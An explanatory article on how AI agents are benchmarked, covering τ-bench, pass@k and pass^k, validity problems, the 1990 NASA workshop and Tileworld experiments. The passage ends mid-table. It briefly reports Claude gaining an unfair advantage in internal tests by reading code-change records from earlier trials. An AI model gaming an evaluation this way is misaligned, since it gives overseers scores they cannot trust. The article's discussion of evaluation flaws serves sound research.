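# Test-beds and metrics for agent systems, and what passing a benchmark does and does not show

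## Agents, test-beds, benchmarks and metrics

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, acts on it, and repeats this over many steps towards a goal. Examples include a robot that serves a parcel counter and a program that talks to an airline's customers and edits their bookings. To compare agents, researchers run them in shared environments and score the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores now shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. But a score is one number, and a run may contain thousands of actions. Two agents with the same score can have behaved very differently, and an agent can score well without the ability the test was meant to measure.

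The idea of an agent has changed little in thirty-five years. In *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991) described an agent as a set of sensors, computers and effectors (parts that act on the world, such as a gripper) joined in a loop, in which each action changes the world and so requires more sensing. In most agents that researchers test today, a language model does the computing, and tools replace the sensors and effectors. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that searches a database or runs code. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) also includes the loop in its definition, and adds that the system works out for itself how to accomplish the task.

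*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service requests, such as changing a flight booking. Its simulated airline has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot look at the database directly, but it has thirteen tools, six of which can alter the records, and a policy document with rules on matters such as refunds and baggage. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. In one conversation, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

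A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and scaffold together. Some writers call the scaffold a harness, but that word is ambiguous because Kirgis and colleagues use it for the system that hosts and grades the test. One attempt at a task is a trial, or run. Its transcript, also called a log or trace, is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Here that includes every message to the customer, every tool call and every result returned.

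The airline's database, its tools and the simulated customer make up a test-bed, which is an environment, usually simulated, where researchers can run, observe and experiment on agents. Rosenschein and Kahn (1993), in *Intelligent Agent Architectures*, wanted a test-bed to offer tasks that can be scored objectively, difficulty that the experimenter can control, and events that occur without waiting for the agent. A test-bed need not have a fixed task. GameBots, a three-dimensional virtual world for research on teams of agents, has many predefined tasks and lets anyone add more, but *Gamebots* states that the platform defines no single benchmark task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The organisers of a 1990 NASA workshop had a similar idea when they asked for an environment, the agent's inputs and outputs, and a metric. τ-bench is a benchmark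 because it adds 50 fixed airline tasks, 115 tasks in a simulated shop, and a way to score them. The international network writes "evaluation" where many others write "benchmark".

The grader is the program, language model or person that decides whether a run counts as a success. In τ-bench it is a program that makes two checks, scores each 0 or 1, and multiplies the scores. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that the task's writers marked as correct, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer needed. An agent that says it has booked a flight scores 0 if the reservation is missing from the database. The metric is the rule that turns what the agent did into a number, such as the share of runs that succeed, the cost, or the points earned.

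### Why agents are harder to score than classifiers

A classifier sorts each input into one of a few categories, and it is scored by comparing its label with the right one. An agent that changes a booking produces no such label. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty of scoring agents to the form of their results, which may be a message, a program or an edited file, so somebody has to devise a way of checking them.

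An agent can make the same booking in many ways, looking up the customer or the flights first and asking its questions in any order. Anthropic advises designers to grade the result rather than the steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. That only works if the designers know the right result. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's script so that, under the policy, only one final database could be correct. If a script did not mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose different cards in different runs, so more than one final database could be correct. They ran an agent on each draft script, read the transcript, removed the ambiguity they found and ran it again.

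The environment also changes. An agent that cancels the wrong reservation must carry on from a damaged database, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. Some changes have nothing to do with the agent under test. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, relied partly on websites that had since changed. One site no longer had a page element that the grader looked for, so the grader marked correct actions as wrong. According to Daniel Kang's post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, OSWorld underestimated agents' performance by 28% in absolute terms as a result of such changes.

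Results also vary between runs. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and in τ-bench the simulated customer phrases the same request differently each time. An agent may therefore complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same setup. This makes a single trial weak evidence about how an agent performs on a particular task. Researchers combine the results of repeated trials in several ways.

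### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

The simplest metric is the pass rate, which is the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials, usually averaged over all the tasks. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports most of its agent results as pass rates, but warns that the pass rate alone can hide important differences.

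With repeated tries there are two further quantities. pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k of them succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds at a flight-change task with probability 0.8 and tries it eight times, the chance that every try fails is 0.2^8, or about 0.0000026, so pass@8 is 1 − 0.2^8, which is almost 1. The chance that the same agent succeeds on every try is 0.8^8, or about 0.17.

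The right metric depends on what one wants to know. The pass rate measures how often a single attempt works. pass@k measures whether the agent can reach a solution at least once in k attempts, which suits work where something can pick out the good attempt afterwards. It became a standard measure for programs that write code, where automatic tests can identify the attempts that work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k. An airline cannot make eight attempts on a live reservation and keep the best one, so it needs to know whether the agent will handle the same request properly every time. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k to measure this. *CAST* (2026), on training agents to call tools reliably, still uses pass^k, applying it to τ-bench and to a variant with more diverse customers.

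In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run n trials of a task, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 trials, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 0.62. Simply squaring the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, and that shortcut comes out too high on average, because chance variation in the observed rate pushes up the average of its square. For a whole benchmark, one averages the estimates over the tasks.

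Averaging over tasks can hide differences between agents. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task has the same expected pass rate as one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the others.

| | Pass rate | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | almost 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

An operator could keep agent B away from the requests it cannot handle, but agent A might fail on any request. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to relying on average success. One of their remedies is outcome consistency, shown in the last column. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, estimated from repeated runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it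 succeeds half the time.

Real agents fall between the two. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the 2024 τ-bench experiments, had a pass rate of about 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 a little under 25%. If it had succeeded with probability 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

This arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, but in a careless set-up they may not be. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the record of code changes from earlier trials. A shortage of memory on the test machine can also make many trials fail together.

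### What a pass can mean

The formulas take each pass or fail as given. Zhu and colleagues name two conditions for trusting these results, outcome validity and task validity, and base a checklist for benchmark designers on them. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test.

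Outcome validity concerns whether the grader scores a run correctly. It should pass an agent that moves the customer to the right flight with the customer's consent, and fail one that books the wrong day. The grader can err in either direction. A false pass is a run that it accepts although the agent did not complete the task properly. Yao and colleagues concede that their grader can make this error. An agent might process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and the final database would look the same as if it had asked.

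A false fail is a run that the grader rejects even though the agent did what the task required. In τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen, but the grader failed the run. CORE-Bench's grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The same model's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after researchers corrected errors of this sort and moved it to a less restrictive scaffold, so the rise cannot be attributed to the grading errors alone.

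Even with a perfect grader, a task can be invalid if it allows a shortcut, which is a way to pass without using the ability the task was meant to test. Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy rules out, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned only empty responses, and so never changed a database. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. They blame the tasks, because an agent could pass them with no knowledge of ticketing rules. One could also blame the grader for passing an agent that never replied to the customer. Which is at fault depends on whether the task was to leave the booking alone or to explain to the customer why it could not change.

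The opposite fault is a task that a capable agent cannot complete. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs from the shop and traced 4 to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's script, which they then fixed.

Even if the grader is right that the customer has the correct flight, and the task required real skill, the score does not show why the agent succeeded. The agent may have read the policy and applied the relevant rule, or it may have guessed correctly from a general sense of how airlines work. Better grading would not settle which, since both runs deserve to pass. In a note for the 1990 workshop, which Drummond and colleagues printed, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe distinguished measures of performance from measures of the factors that supposedly cause it.

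Finding the cause takes a further experiment. Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the agent's instructions and ran the tasks again. In the shop, GPT-4o's pass rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there probably owed little to the written rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more intricate and arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The older GPT-3.5 barely changed on the airline tasks, from 10.8% to 9.6%, apparently because it had never made much use of the rules. The small drop in the shop would be a flaw in the tasks if they were meant to test rule-following specifically. They may be fine as a test of customer service in general, in which case the result is information about the agent. Because the experiment compares averages, it does not identify which runs depended on the policy. A transcript can show that an agent cited the baggage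 rule before it acted, but not what the agent would have done without the rule.

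## The 1990 NASA workshop and the arguments over common tests

Thirty-seven researchers met at NASA's Ames Research Center in California on 25 June 1990 to discuss how to test agents. NASA and DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for the meeting, and NASA ran it with Teleos Research, a company in Palo Alto. By then, research groups had proposed many agent architectures, which are general schemes for building agents. Drummond and colleagues, who edited the notes of the meeting, wrote that it was often unclear how one architecture was better than another. The groups did not share a vocabulary, since some described their systems in terms of "productions" and others in terms of "wires" or "problem spaces". The sponsors wanted a way to choose between architectures by experiment.

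Mark Drummond and Leslie Kaelbling, two of the organisers, argued for shared tests in a paper later that year, which Rosenschein and Kahn reprinted. An engineer who needed to control a factory machine had no good way to choose between two existing systems, PRS and O-Plan. Engineers had applied PRS to the Space Shuttle's reaction control system and O-Plan to the sequencing of spacecraft missions. If both systems ran the same tasks, the engineer could compare them. Drummond and Kaelbling thought shared tests would help researchers even more, since they otherwise had little to guide them except a sense of mathematical elegance. If an architecture kept failing on certain tasks, its designers could look for what those tasks had in common and change the design.

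### Choosing the task and the metric together

The organisers asked for an environment, inputs and outputs, and a metric, and they also wanted people to choose tasks and metrics together. Slides by Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford, whose group worked on monitoring intensive-care patients, help explain why.

One of Hayes-Roth's metrics multiplies correctness by importance for each response the agent makes before its deadline, then adds up the results. Another uses the same total, but the score is zero if the agent fails to respond acceptably to critical events. Suppose a patient has one crisis, with importance 10, and twenty minor alarms, each with importance 1. An agent that handles all the minor alarms but misses the crisis scores 20 on the first metric, while an agent that handles the crisis and eight minor alarms scores 18. On the second metric, they score 0 and 18. The environment, inputs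 and outputs are the same under both metrics, so describing only those would not establish which agent did better.

The participants listed 28 possible tasks, from servicing satellites to cleaning a teenager's room. The organisers then identified nine ways tasks differ, such as whether they have deadlines, whether the world changes by itself, and how reliable the agent's sensors are. The participants did not reach a consensus, and the organisers had not expected one.

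### The diversity metric

Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell, of Carnegie Mellon University, thought the strength of an intelligent system lay in the range of tasks it could take on. In a proposal that Drummond and colleagues printed, they suggested measuring that range directly by testing a system together with a developer, a skilled person who can instruct or reprogram it. Both may know the general domain in advance, but not the task. A clock starts when they learn the task and the level of competence it requires. The developer can then change the system in any way, and the clock stops when the system performs the task by itself.

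The diversity of the system is the set of tasks it can master within an acceptable time:

diversity = {tasks t in the domain such that T(t) ≤ L}

Here T(t) is the elapsed time for task t, including any reprogramming, and L is the time limit, which depends on how people will use the system. The table gives invented times for two office robots. Robot A is built for delivering letters, while robot B is easier to adapt.

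| Task | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Fetch a box | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Guide a visitor | 30 hours | 5 hours |
| Water the plants | 50 hours | 12 hours |

Robot A masters two tasks and robot B three when the limit is eight hours, but when it is one hour, A masters one and B none. Carbonell, Mitchell and Newell expected this sort of reversal, with specialised systems winning where tasks are stable and adaptable ones where tasks keep changing. They also conceded that the metric counts all the reprogramming time against a single performance. If a developer spends 30 hours preparing robot A to guide visitors, and it then guides a thousand of them, the preparation comes to less than two minutes per visitor.

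The scheme prevents developers from spending months preparing for a particular task, because they do not know the task until timing starts. However, the result depends on both the system and the developer, so a very good programmer could make a clumsy system look adaptable. Testing each system with several developers would help to separate their effects.

Paul Rosenbloom, of the University of Southern California, raised a broader form of this problem. Most architectures are flexible enough to do almost anything if their users are ingenious enough. When an agent passes a test, the architecture may have supplied the ability or merely allowed a programmer to add it. Rosenbloom argued that benchmark results for architectures are impossible to interpret without knowing which happened and how much effort the user had to make. The diversity metric accounts for the user's effort, but not for whether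 the architecture supplied the ability.

Drummond and Kaelbling accepted part of this. They replied that a benchmark evaluates one system built with an architecture, not the architecture itself. If people using an architecture kept succeeding on a wide range of tasks, that would be indirect evidence that it was useful. The evidence would be better if those people varied in skill, since an architecture popular in the strongest laboratories would accumulate successes whether or not it was useful.

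### What kind of world to test in

Pat Langley, of NASA Ames, wanted experiments that would increase understanding rather than a competition. An experimenter might disable one component of an agent, or change the number of obstacles, the chance that the agent's actions work, or the speed at which the world changes, and then measure the effect on the quality of the agent's behaviour, the share of problems it solved, or the time it took. Langley thought one system would seldom be better everywhere, so the useful finding would be the conditions under which each did better. Langley favoured artificial worlds for this work because the features of real problems come bundled together. Early experiments might show only that unreliable actions hurt one planner more than another. Later ones should make it possible to predict how well an agent will do in situations nobody has tried.

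John Laird, of the University of Michigan, drew up a long list of features that a suite of benchmarks should cover, such as whether the agent can recover from a failure and whether other agents help or hinder it. He also pointed out that benchmarks can differ in how much of the agent they specify. If a benchmark specifies only a room and a goal, designers choose the camera, the arm and the program, and the scores measure whole robots. If it also specifies the camera and the arm, the scores come closer to measuring the programs. Martha Pollack, of the research institute SRI, presented Tileworld, a simulated world with adjustable difficulty, as a way to study how the best design depends on the environment.

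David Chapman, of Teleos, objected to the way artificial worlds usually represent uncertainty, which is by adding random variation in some simple pattern. In the real world, he argued, much of what looks random to an agent has a structure the agent can use, even without knowing the cause. For example, an office door might stick on wet days, and a robot could learn to take another route when it rains. If a simulator makes every door stick at random one time in ten, the robot has nothing to learn, so a simplified world can be harder than the real one.

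Chapman had worked on two programs, Pengi and Sonja, that played video games full of moving objects, and he attributed their success partly to helpful features of the games. Objects moved slowly compared with the program's decisions, most of them were irrelevant at any given moment, and the important ones were easy to spot. An architecture that relies on such features will look good only in domains that have them. Chapman concluded that no single domain can serve as an accurate benchmark, and asked for a suite of domains that varied in the difficulties they posed and the resources they offered. Langley's experiments are limited for the same reason, since results from raising the chance that an action fails at random may not apply to failures that follow a pattern.

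Rodney Brooks, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distrusted simulation more generally. In his slides, he called simulations "doomed to succeed", a line borrowed from other roboticists, and complained that they give agents too little to sense and draw researchers towards the wrong problems. He suggested tasks for real robots, such as getting from one place to another, building a map or staying hidden, and wanted a standard robot cheap enough for every laboratory. In physical tests, however, nobody can give every robot the same recorded sequence of inputs, and differences too small for the sensors to register may lead to quite different behaviour.

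Drummond and Kaelbling proposed using both simulated and real-world tests. They wrote that success in a simulation does not guarantee success in the world, but that failure in a simulation will often mean failure in the world. On that view, a simulator can be used to rule out bad designs before testing them in the world. Chapman's argument casts some doubt on this, because an agent may fail in a simulator because the simulator lacks the structure that the agent would have used.

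### "Benchmarks Are Not Enough"

Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, of the University of Massachusetts, could not attend the 1990 workshop but sent a two-page paper. In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (1988), they had argued that evaluation should tell researchers how and why their programs work. In the 1990 paper, they complained that it had come to mean showing that a program performs well. Benchmarks would standardise these demonstrations, which they called a small step forward, but researchers would still only be demonstrating performance.

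Their first complaint is that papers seldom asked whether something else could explain a system's behaviour equally well. A typical paper proposed that some component X was sufficient to produce a behaviour Y, and supported this by building a system with X that did Y. But if a delivery robot with an elaborate route planner completes 90% of its deliveries, and also completes 90% when it simply follows the left-hand wall, the planner is probably not the reason for its success. To find the reason, an experimenter has to measure the supposed cause as well as the result, for example by varying how far ahead the robot plans and seeing whether the number of completed deliveries changes. Cohen and Howe wanted the workshop to discuss both sorts of measure.

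Cohen and Howe also thought that benchmarks could do harm. Researchers who aim for a benchmark tend to treat any behaviour that does not serve it as a bug, and remove it. If the delivery robot kept going back to look at corridors it had already passed, for example, its builders would suppress the behaviour because it wastes time. If they investigated it instead, they might find that the robot's map goes out of date faster than they had assumed, which would matter for other robots too. Cohen and Howe feared that researchers would end up with systems that do what their makers expect, and learn nothing new from them. They gave no example of a discovery lost in this way, so the worry is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

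The argument is a stronger objection to relying on benchmarks alone than to having them. Cohen and Howe allowed that somebody might design a benchmark with causal hypotheses in mind, so long as nobody accepted it as a substitute for them. A familiar set of problems can also help researchers find a cause, as an experiment from the same year shows. Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, praises Oren Etzioni's study of PRODIGY/EBL, a problem-solving program that learns by constructing explanations. Etzioni suspected that the program did well mainly because the problems' structure allowed non-recursive explanations, which do not lead back to another problem of the same kind. When Etzioni altered a standard block-stacking puzzle to remove this structure, the program performed worse. Another program, which extracted the non-recursive explanations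 directly, did as well as PRODIGY/EBL on an existing set of problems. Both results support Etzioni's explanation, and both depended on having known problems for comparison.

The remaining disagreement was about how researchers would behave. Drummond and Kaelbling agreed that it is "deeply uninteresting" to ask which system got the highest score without asking why. They expected researchers to respond to a bad score by looking for the cause, while Cohen and Howe expected them to adjust their systems until the score improved. Neither side had evidence about which would happen. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, later reported a similar problem in research on algorithms, where competitive tests showed which algorithm was faster but not why, and took up time that could have gone into controlled experiments.

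Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, conceded that even a well-designed controlled experiment in an artificial world may produce results that matter nowhere else. Cohen thought the best protection was to begin with a question that other researchers also want to answer.

### What researchers reported in 1990

Cohen's 1991 survey gives some idea of how researchers were evaluating their work. It covers 150 of the 160 papers at a large AI conference held in Boston a month after the workshop. The papers came from all areas of AI, not only work on agents.

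| What the paper contained | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 89% |
| Some kind of analysis | 69% |
| Trials beyond a single example | 42% |
| A demonstration of performance | 30% |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 17% |
| A further investigation of results | 16% |

Cohen counted a paper as demonstrating performance if it measured performance on a reasonably large sample of problems, tested a technique on a range of problems, or compared techniques. He did not count the bare claim that a program works, or a calculation of its worst-case running time, as a hypothesis. Only eight papers reported a result that surprised the researchers, and four reported a negative result.

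These figures support the claim that hypotheses were rare, but they fit less well with the claim that evaluation had turned into demonstrating performance, because 70% of the papers did not demonstrate performance either. Even among the 22 papers that were mainly about a complete system and described trials beyond a single example, only 8 demonstrated performance by Cohen's lenient standard. Common benchmarks would have been an improvement for such a field, and Cohen did prefer them to unsupported claims of success.

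One person classified all the papers, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. Cohen acknowledged this and asked for volunteers to check. Some categories required difficult judgements, so another reader might have produced somewhat different figures, though only a very different reading would have found hypotheses in many of the papers.

Cohen first wrote that benchmarks would increase the number of demonstrations but not the number of hypotheses, then added that this "states the case too strongly". Benchmarks can supply common criteria, and Drummond had pointed out that a poor result may push researchers to find out why their system did badly. The survey cannot settle the matter because it does not compare research that used benchmarks with research that did not.

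In Cohen's view the underlying problem was that researchers had no models from which to predict how their systems would behave. One of the exceptions was a study by Steven Minton, who had attended the workshop, and three colleagues. They analysed a method for problems such as scheduling, in which a program must give each of many variables a value without breaking any constraints. The method starts with a faulty solution and repairs it by changing one variable at a time to the value that causes the fewest conflicts. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probability that it picks a wrong value has an upper limit:

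Pr(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

Here k is the number of values to choose from, c is the number of constraints on the variable, p is the probability that a wrong value breaks a given constraint, and d is the number of variables that still have wrong values. A wrong value breaks pc constraints on average. The right value breaks at most d, because it can conflict only with variables that are wrong. The limit applies when pc is larger than d, and the closer the two are, the harder it is to tell a wrong value from the right one.

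With k = 4, c = 40 and p = 0.5, a wrong value breaks 20 constraints on average. If 5 variables are still wrong, the probability of a mistake is at most about 0.00004. If 15 are wrong, that limit rises to 0.86. According to the formula, the method should be reliable when it starts near a solution, but there is little assurance when it starts far away. The method's average success rate on a benchmark would not show this dependence on the starting point.

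Cohen was also cautious about asking everyone to experiment in the same test-bed. A shared test-bed makes results easier to compare, but a finding is more convincing if it holds in several different environments, and researchers need a model to predict where it will hold.

### The test-bed that the project built

The project behind the workshop ended in December 1993 with a working test-bed and a final report by Rosenschein and Kahn. Most previous tests of agent architectures had used simulated worlds, so Teleos built a physical one. A robot with an arm and cameras moves on an overhead frame between storage areas and a service counter, where people drop off or collect packages. In the basic task, customers type their requests at a terminal, and the robot starts with a list of package locations. In the extended task, the robot has to notice customers through its cameras, work out what they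 want and recognise packages by colour.

In the extended task, customers still typed their details into the terminal so that the testers could time each transaction. An agent could have read those details and avoided most of the visual perception, so Rosenschein and Kahn wanted the scoring to penalise any agent that used the terminal.

Rosenschein and Kahn's metrics include how long a customer waits for service, how long the whole transaction takes, how much time the agent spends on handling packages, on perception and on talking to the customer, and how accurate its perception is. They proposed adding these up, weighted by importance, to get an overall score. They warned that averages could mislead, since an agent with a very good average speed might still get stuck forever on one unusual case.

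They tried the test-bed with one simple agent, which handled packages of sweets in 11 drop-offs and 10 pick-ups. Movement took most of the time, while each use of the colour recognition system took only about two seconds. Pick-ups took about 38 seconds longer than drop-offs on average, mostly because customers showed the robot what they wanted by handing it a sample, which it had to examine and give back before going to the storage area. Rosenschein and Kahn suggested that a better agent could do several things at once, or fetch two packages in one trip. They used the breakdown of times to form a hypothesis about what made the agent slow, as Cohen and Howe would have wished, but they did not build a second agent to test it.

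Rosenschein and Kahn reported that the agent successfully carried out the extended task, with some exceptions. The storage areas were empty at the start, customers made one request at a time, and the agent had little ability to recover from errors in sensing or movement. These exceptions removed much of the task's intended difficulty, since Rosenschein and Kahn had listed overlapping customers and unreliable perception among its main challenges. To collect a package, the robot went to the place where it had last put it, closed its gripper without looking, and brought back whatever it had grasped. The published timings do not show how often it brought the right package. The purpose of the project was to compare two architectures, but Rosenschein and Kahn could not do so because they tested only one agent.

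## Tileworld, a simulated world with adjustable difficulty

Tileworld is a test-bed that runs entirely on a computer, so a researcher can put many versions of an agent through thousands of trials and change the simulated world from one trial to the next. The parcel-counter trials, by contrast, needed a real robot and a real customer for each transaction. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990, at the Boston conference whose papers Cohen surveyed.

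### The grid and its settings

Tileworld is a grid of squares containing a simulated robot, tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent's only aim is to score as many points as it can by filling holes with tiles, and it has to go round the obstacles. Each hole has its own point value. Objects appear and disappear while the agent works, so a hole may vanish before the agent gets there, or a more valuable one may open nearby.

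Pollack's slides for the NASA workshop, which Drummond and colleagues printed, map Tileworld onto a delivery robot's work. The grid represents hallways, and a tile represents the object to deliver. The appearance of a hole represents a delivery request, and the hole is the destination. Pollack thought logistics planning, load scheduling and malfunction handling could be mapped in a similar way.

The slides list five features of the world that a researcher can adjust.

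| Setting | What the researcher can vary |
|---|---|
| Dynamism | How often the world changes |
| Unpredictability | How hard it is to foresee the changes |
| Spread of task difficulty | Whether all holes are about equally hard to fill, or some are much harder |
| Spread of task value | Whether all holes carry similar points, or some carry many more |
| Time limits | Whether the limits on finishing a task are strict or flexible |

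The agent is adjustable too. Pollack used a design called IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture, which she had developed with Michael Bratman and David Israel. IRMA addresses the fact that thinking takes time, which is a problem for any agent in a changing world. By the time an agent has compared all the holes on the grid, some may have disappeared and others opened.

The researcher can set how fast the agent acts relative to how fast it thinks, how it compares its options, and how much better a new option must be before the agent interrupts its current plan to deliberate again. For example, if the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points when one worth 8 appears, the improvement is 2 points. With a threshold of 5 points, the agent keeps walking, but with a threshold of 1 point, it stops to consider which hole to go for.

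### Matching agents to worlds

Pollack wanted adjustable tests because the right design for an agent depends on its environment and its tasks. An agent that does better than another in one world may do worse in a world that changes twice as fast.

The aim of the project was to find a mapping from worlds to designs. Given the features of the environment and the features of the agent that the designer cannot change, the mapping would give the best values for the agent's other features. For instance, a delivery robot may have a slow computer, which fixes its ratio of acting to thinking. The designer could use the mapping to find, from that ratio and the rate of delivery requests, how readily the robot should reconsider its plans.

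Using a single adjustable agent also reduces what Pollack called implementation noise. If two laboratories each write their own agent, the difference in scores may reflect programming skill rather than design. When a researcher changes one setting in one program, the quality of the code stays the same. Hooker later made a similar complaint about competitive tests of algorithms, which require polished code and make fair comparisons difficult.

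A complete mapping with ten values for each of the five world settings and three agent settings would require testing 100 million combinations. In practice, researchers have to vary only one or two settings and hold the others fixed, and their results may depend on the fixed values they chose.

Pollack also wanted to keep the world abstract, so that the results would not depend on the details of one application. In her slides, she criticises Phoenix, a forest-fire simulator, as complex, closely tied to firefighting and short of well-defined metrics. She concludes that benchmarks can be useful in planning research, but should be "multi-dimensional and tunable".

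### A world with too little to think about

Early work with Tileworld showed that it gave the agent very little to deliberate about, according to Pollack in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Every goal was to fill a hole, and a hole was worth the same number of points however the agent filled it. This is a problem of task validity if the test is meant to measure the value of deliberation, because an agent could do well without deliberating well.

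Pollack's group therefore gave the agent more choices. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and the agent earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It might have to choose between a nearby tile of the wrong shape and a distant one of the right shape. The agent had previously pushed one tile at a time, but now it could carry several, though this burned fuel faster. It had to refuel at a filling station. Its goals could also include building stockpiles of particular shapes at certain places on the grid.

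Each addition made the world harder to analyse, so the group added only what its planned experiments needed. Pollack called this a minimalist policy and admitted that it gave up realism, at least in the short run, for enough control to run systematic experiments.

### Bold agents and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the original Tileworld to study how committed an agent should be to its plans, such as whether it should stop and reconsider when halfway to a hole. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, describe the two extremes as a bold agent, which finishes its whole current plan before reconsidering, and a cautious agent, which reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff tested both policies in several types of environment, and Pollack credits their experiments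 with showing that commitment is useful.

Comparing agents across environments requires some care with the metric, because a world that changes faster also offers more holes. Pollack used effectiveness, which is a normalised version of the agent's score. A simple way to normalise the score is to divide it by the points that were on offer:

effectiveness = points earned / total points of all the holes that appeared

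Suppose 10 holes worth a total of 60 points appear in a slow world, and the agent fills holes worth 27. Its effectiveness is 27/60, or 0.45. In a faster world, 40 holes worth a total of 240 points appear in the same time, and the agent fills holes worth 48. Its effectiveness is 48/240, or 0.20. The agent's raw score is higher in the faster world, but it misses four-fifths of the available points there, compared with just over half in the slow world.

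Which policy is more effective should depend both on how fast the world changes and on how long the agent takes to think. A simplified case illustrates this. Suppose that every hole is worth 6 points and is 10 steps away, and that there is always another hole to go to. A tick is the time it takes the agent to move one step. With probability q, the hole vanishes when the agent is halfway there. The bold agent walks the full 10 steps regardless. The cautious agent stops halfway, spends c ticks thinking, and turns to another hole if the first one has gone. In the long run, their average points per tick are

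bold = 6(1 − q) / 10

cautious = 6(1 − q) / (10 + c − 5q)

The cautious agent thinks for c ticks on every journey and saves 5 ticks of walking on a fraction q of them, so it does better when c is less than 5q.

| Share of holes that vanish (q) | Thinking time (c) | Bold, points per tick | Cautious, points per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
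| 0.6 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

When thinking takes 2 ticks, the bold agent does better in the slow world and the cautious agent does better in the fast one. When thinking takes 4 ticks, the bold agent does better in both. A benchmark with one fixed world and one fixed thinking time would produce only one row of this table, and readers couldn't tell from the score that the order reverses under other settings.

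### How the value of commitment changed with the speed of the world

Pollack set out to repeat Kinny and Georgeff's result in the richer version of Tileworld and to extend it by testing a strategy called filtering. An agent that filters commits to the goals it has already adopted and tends to pass over new options that conflict with them, unless an option looks important enough to trigger an override. Such an agent will sometimes pass up a better hole, but Pollack hypothesized that it would still do better overall because it spends less time thinking.

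The experiment varied the strength of the agent's commitment, across 14 levels, and the average rate at which the world changed, across 11. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one always interrupted its work to weigh up the changes it noticed. Pollack ran 51 trials of each of the 154 combinations, or 7,854 in all, and each trial lasted 80,000 ticks. Preliminary tests had established how long the trials had to be, and how many were needed, for the average effectiveness to stabilize.

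More committed agents tended to be more effective. Some of the lines for the 14 levels crossed, but the trend was clear. The next table compares the most and least committed agents at each rate of change. In the table, t is the difference in their average effectiveness divided by a measure of the uncertainty in that difference. P is the probability of getting such a large difference by chance if the two agents were equally effective.

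| Rate of change | t | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | below 0.15 |
| 3 | 3.13 | below 0.0025 |
| 5 | 3.15 | below 0.0025 |
| 7 | 4.13 | below 0.0005 |
| 10 | 5.73 | below 0.0005 |
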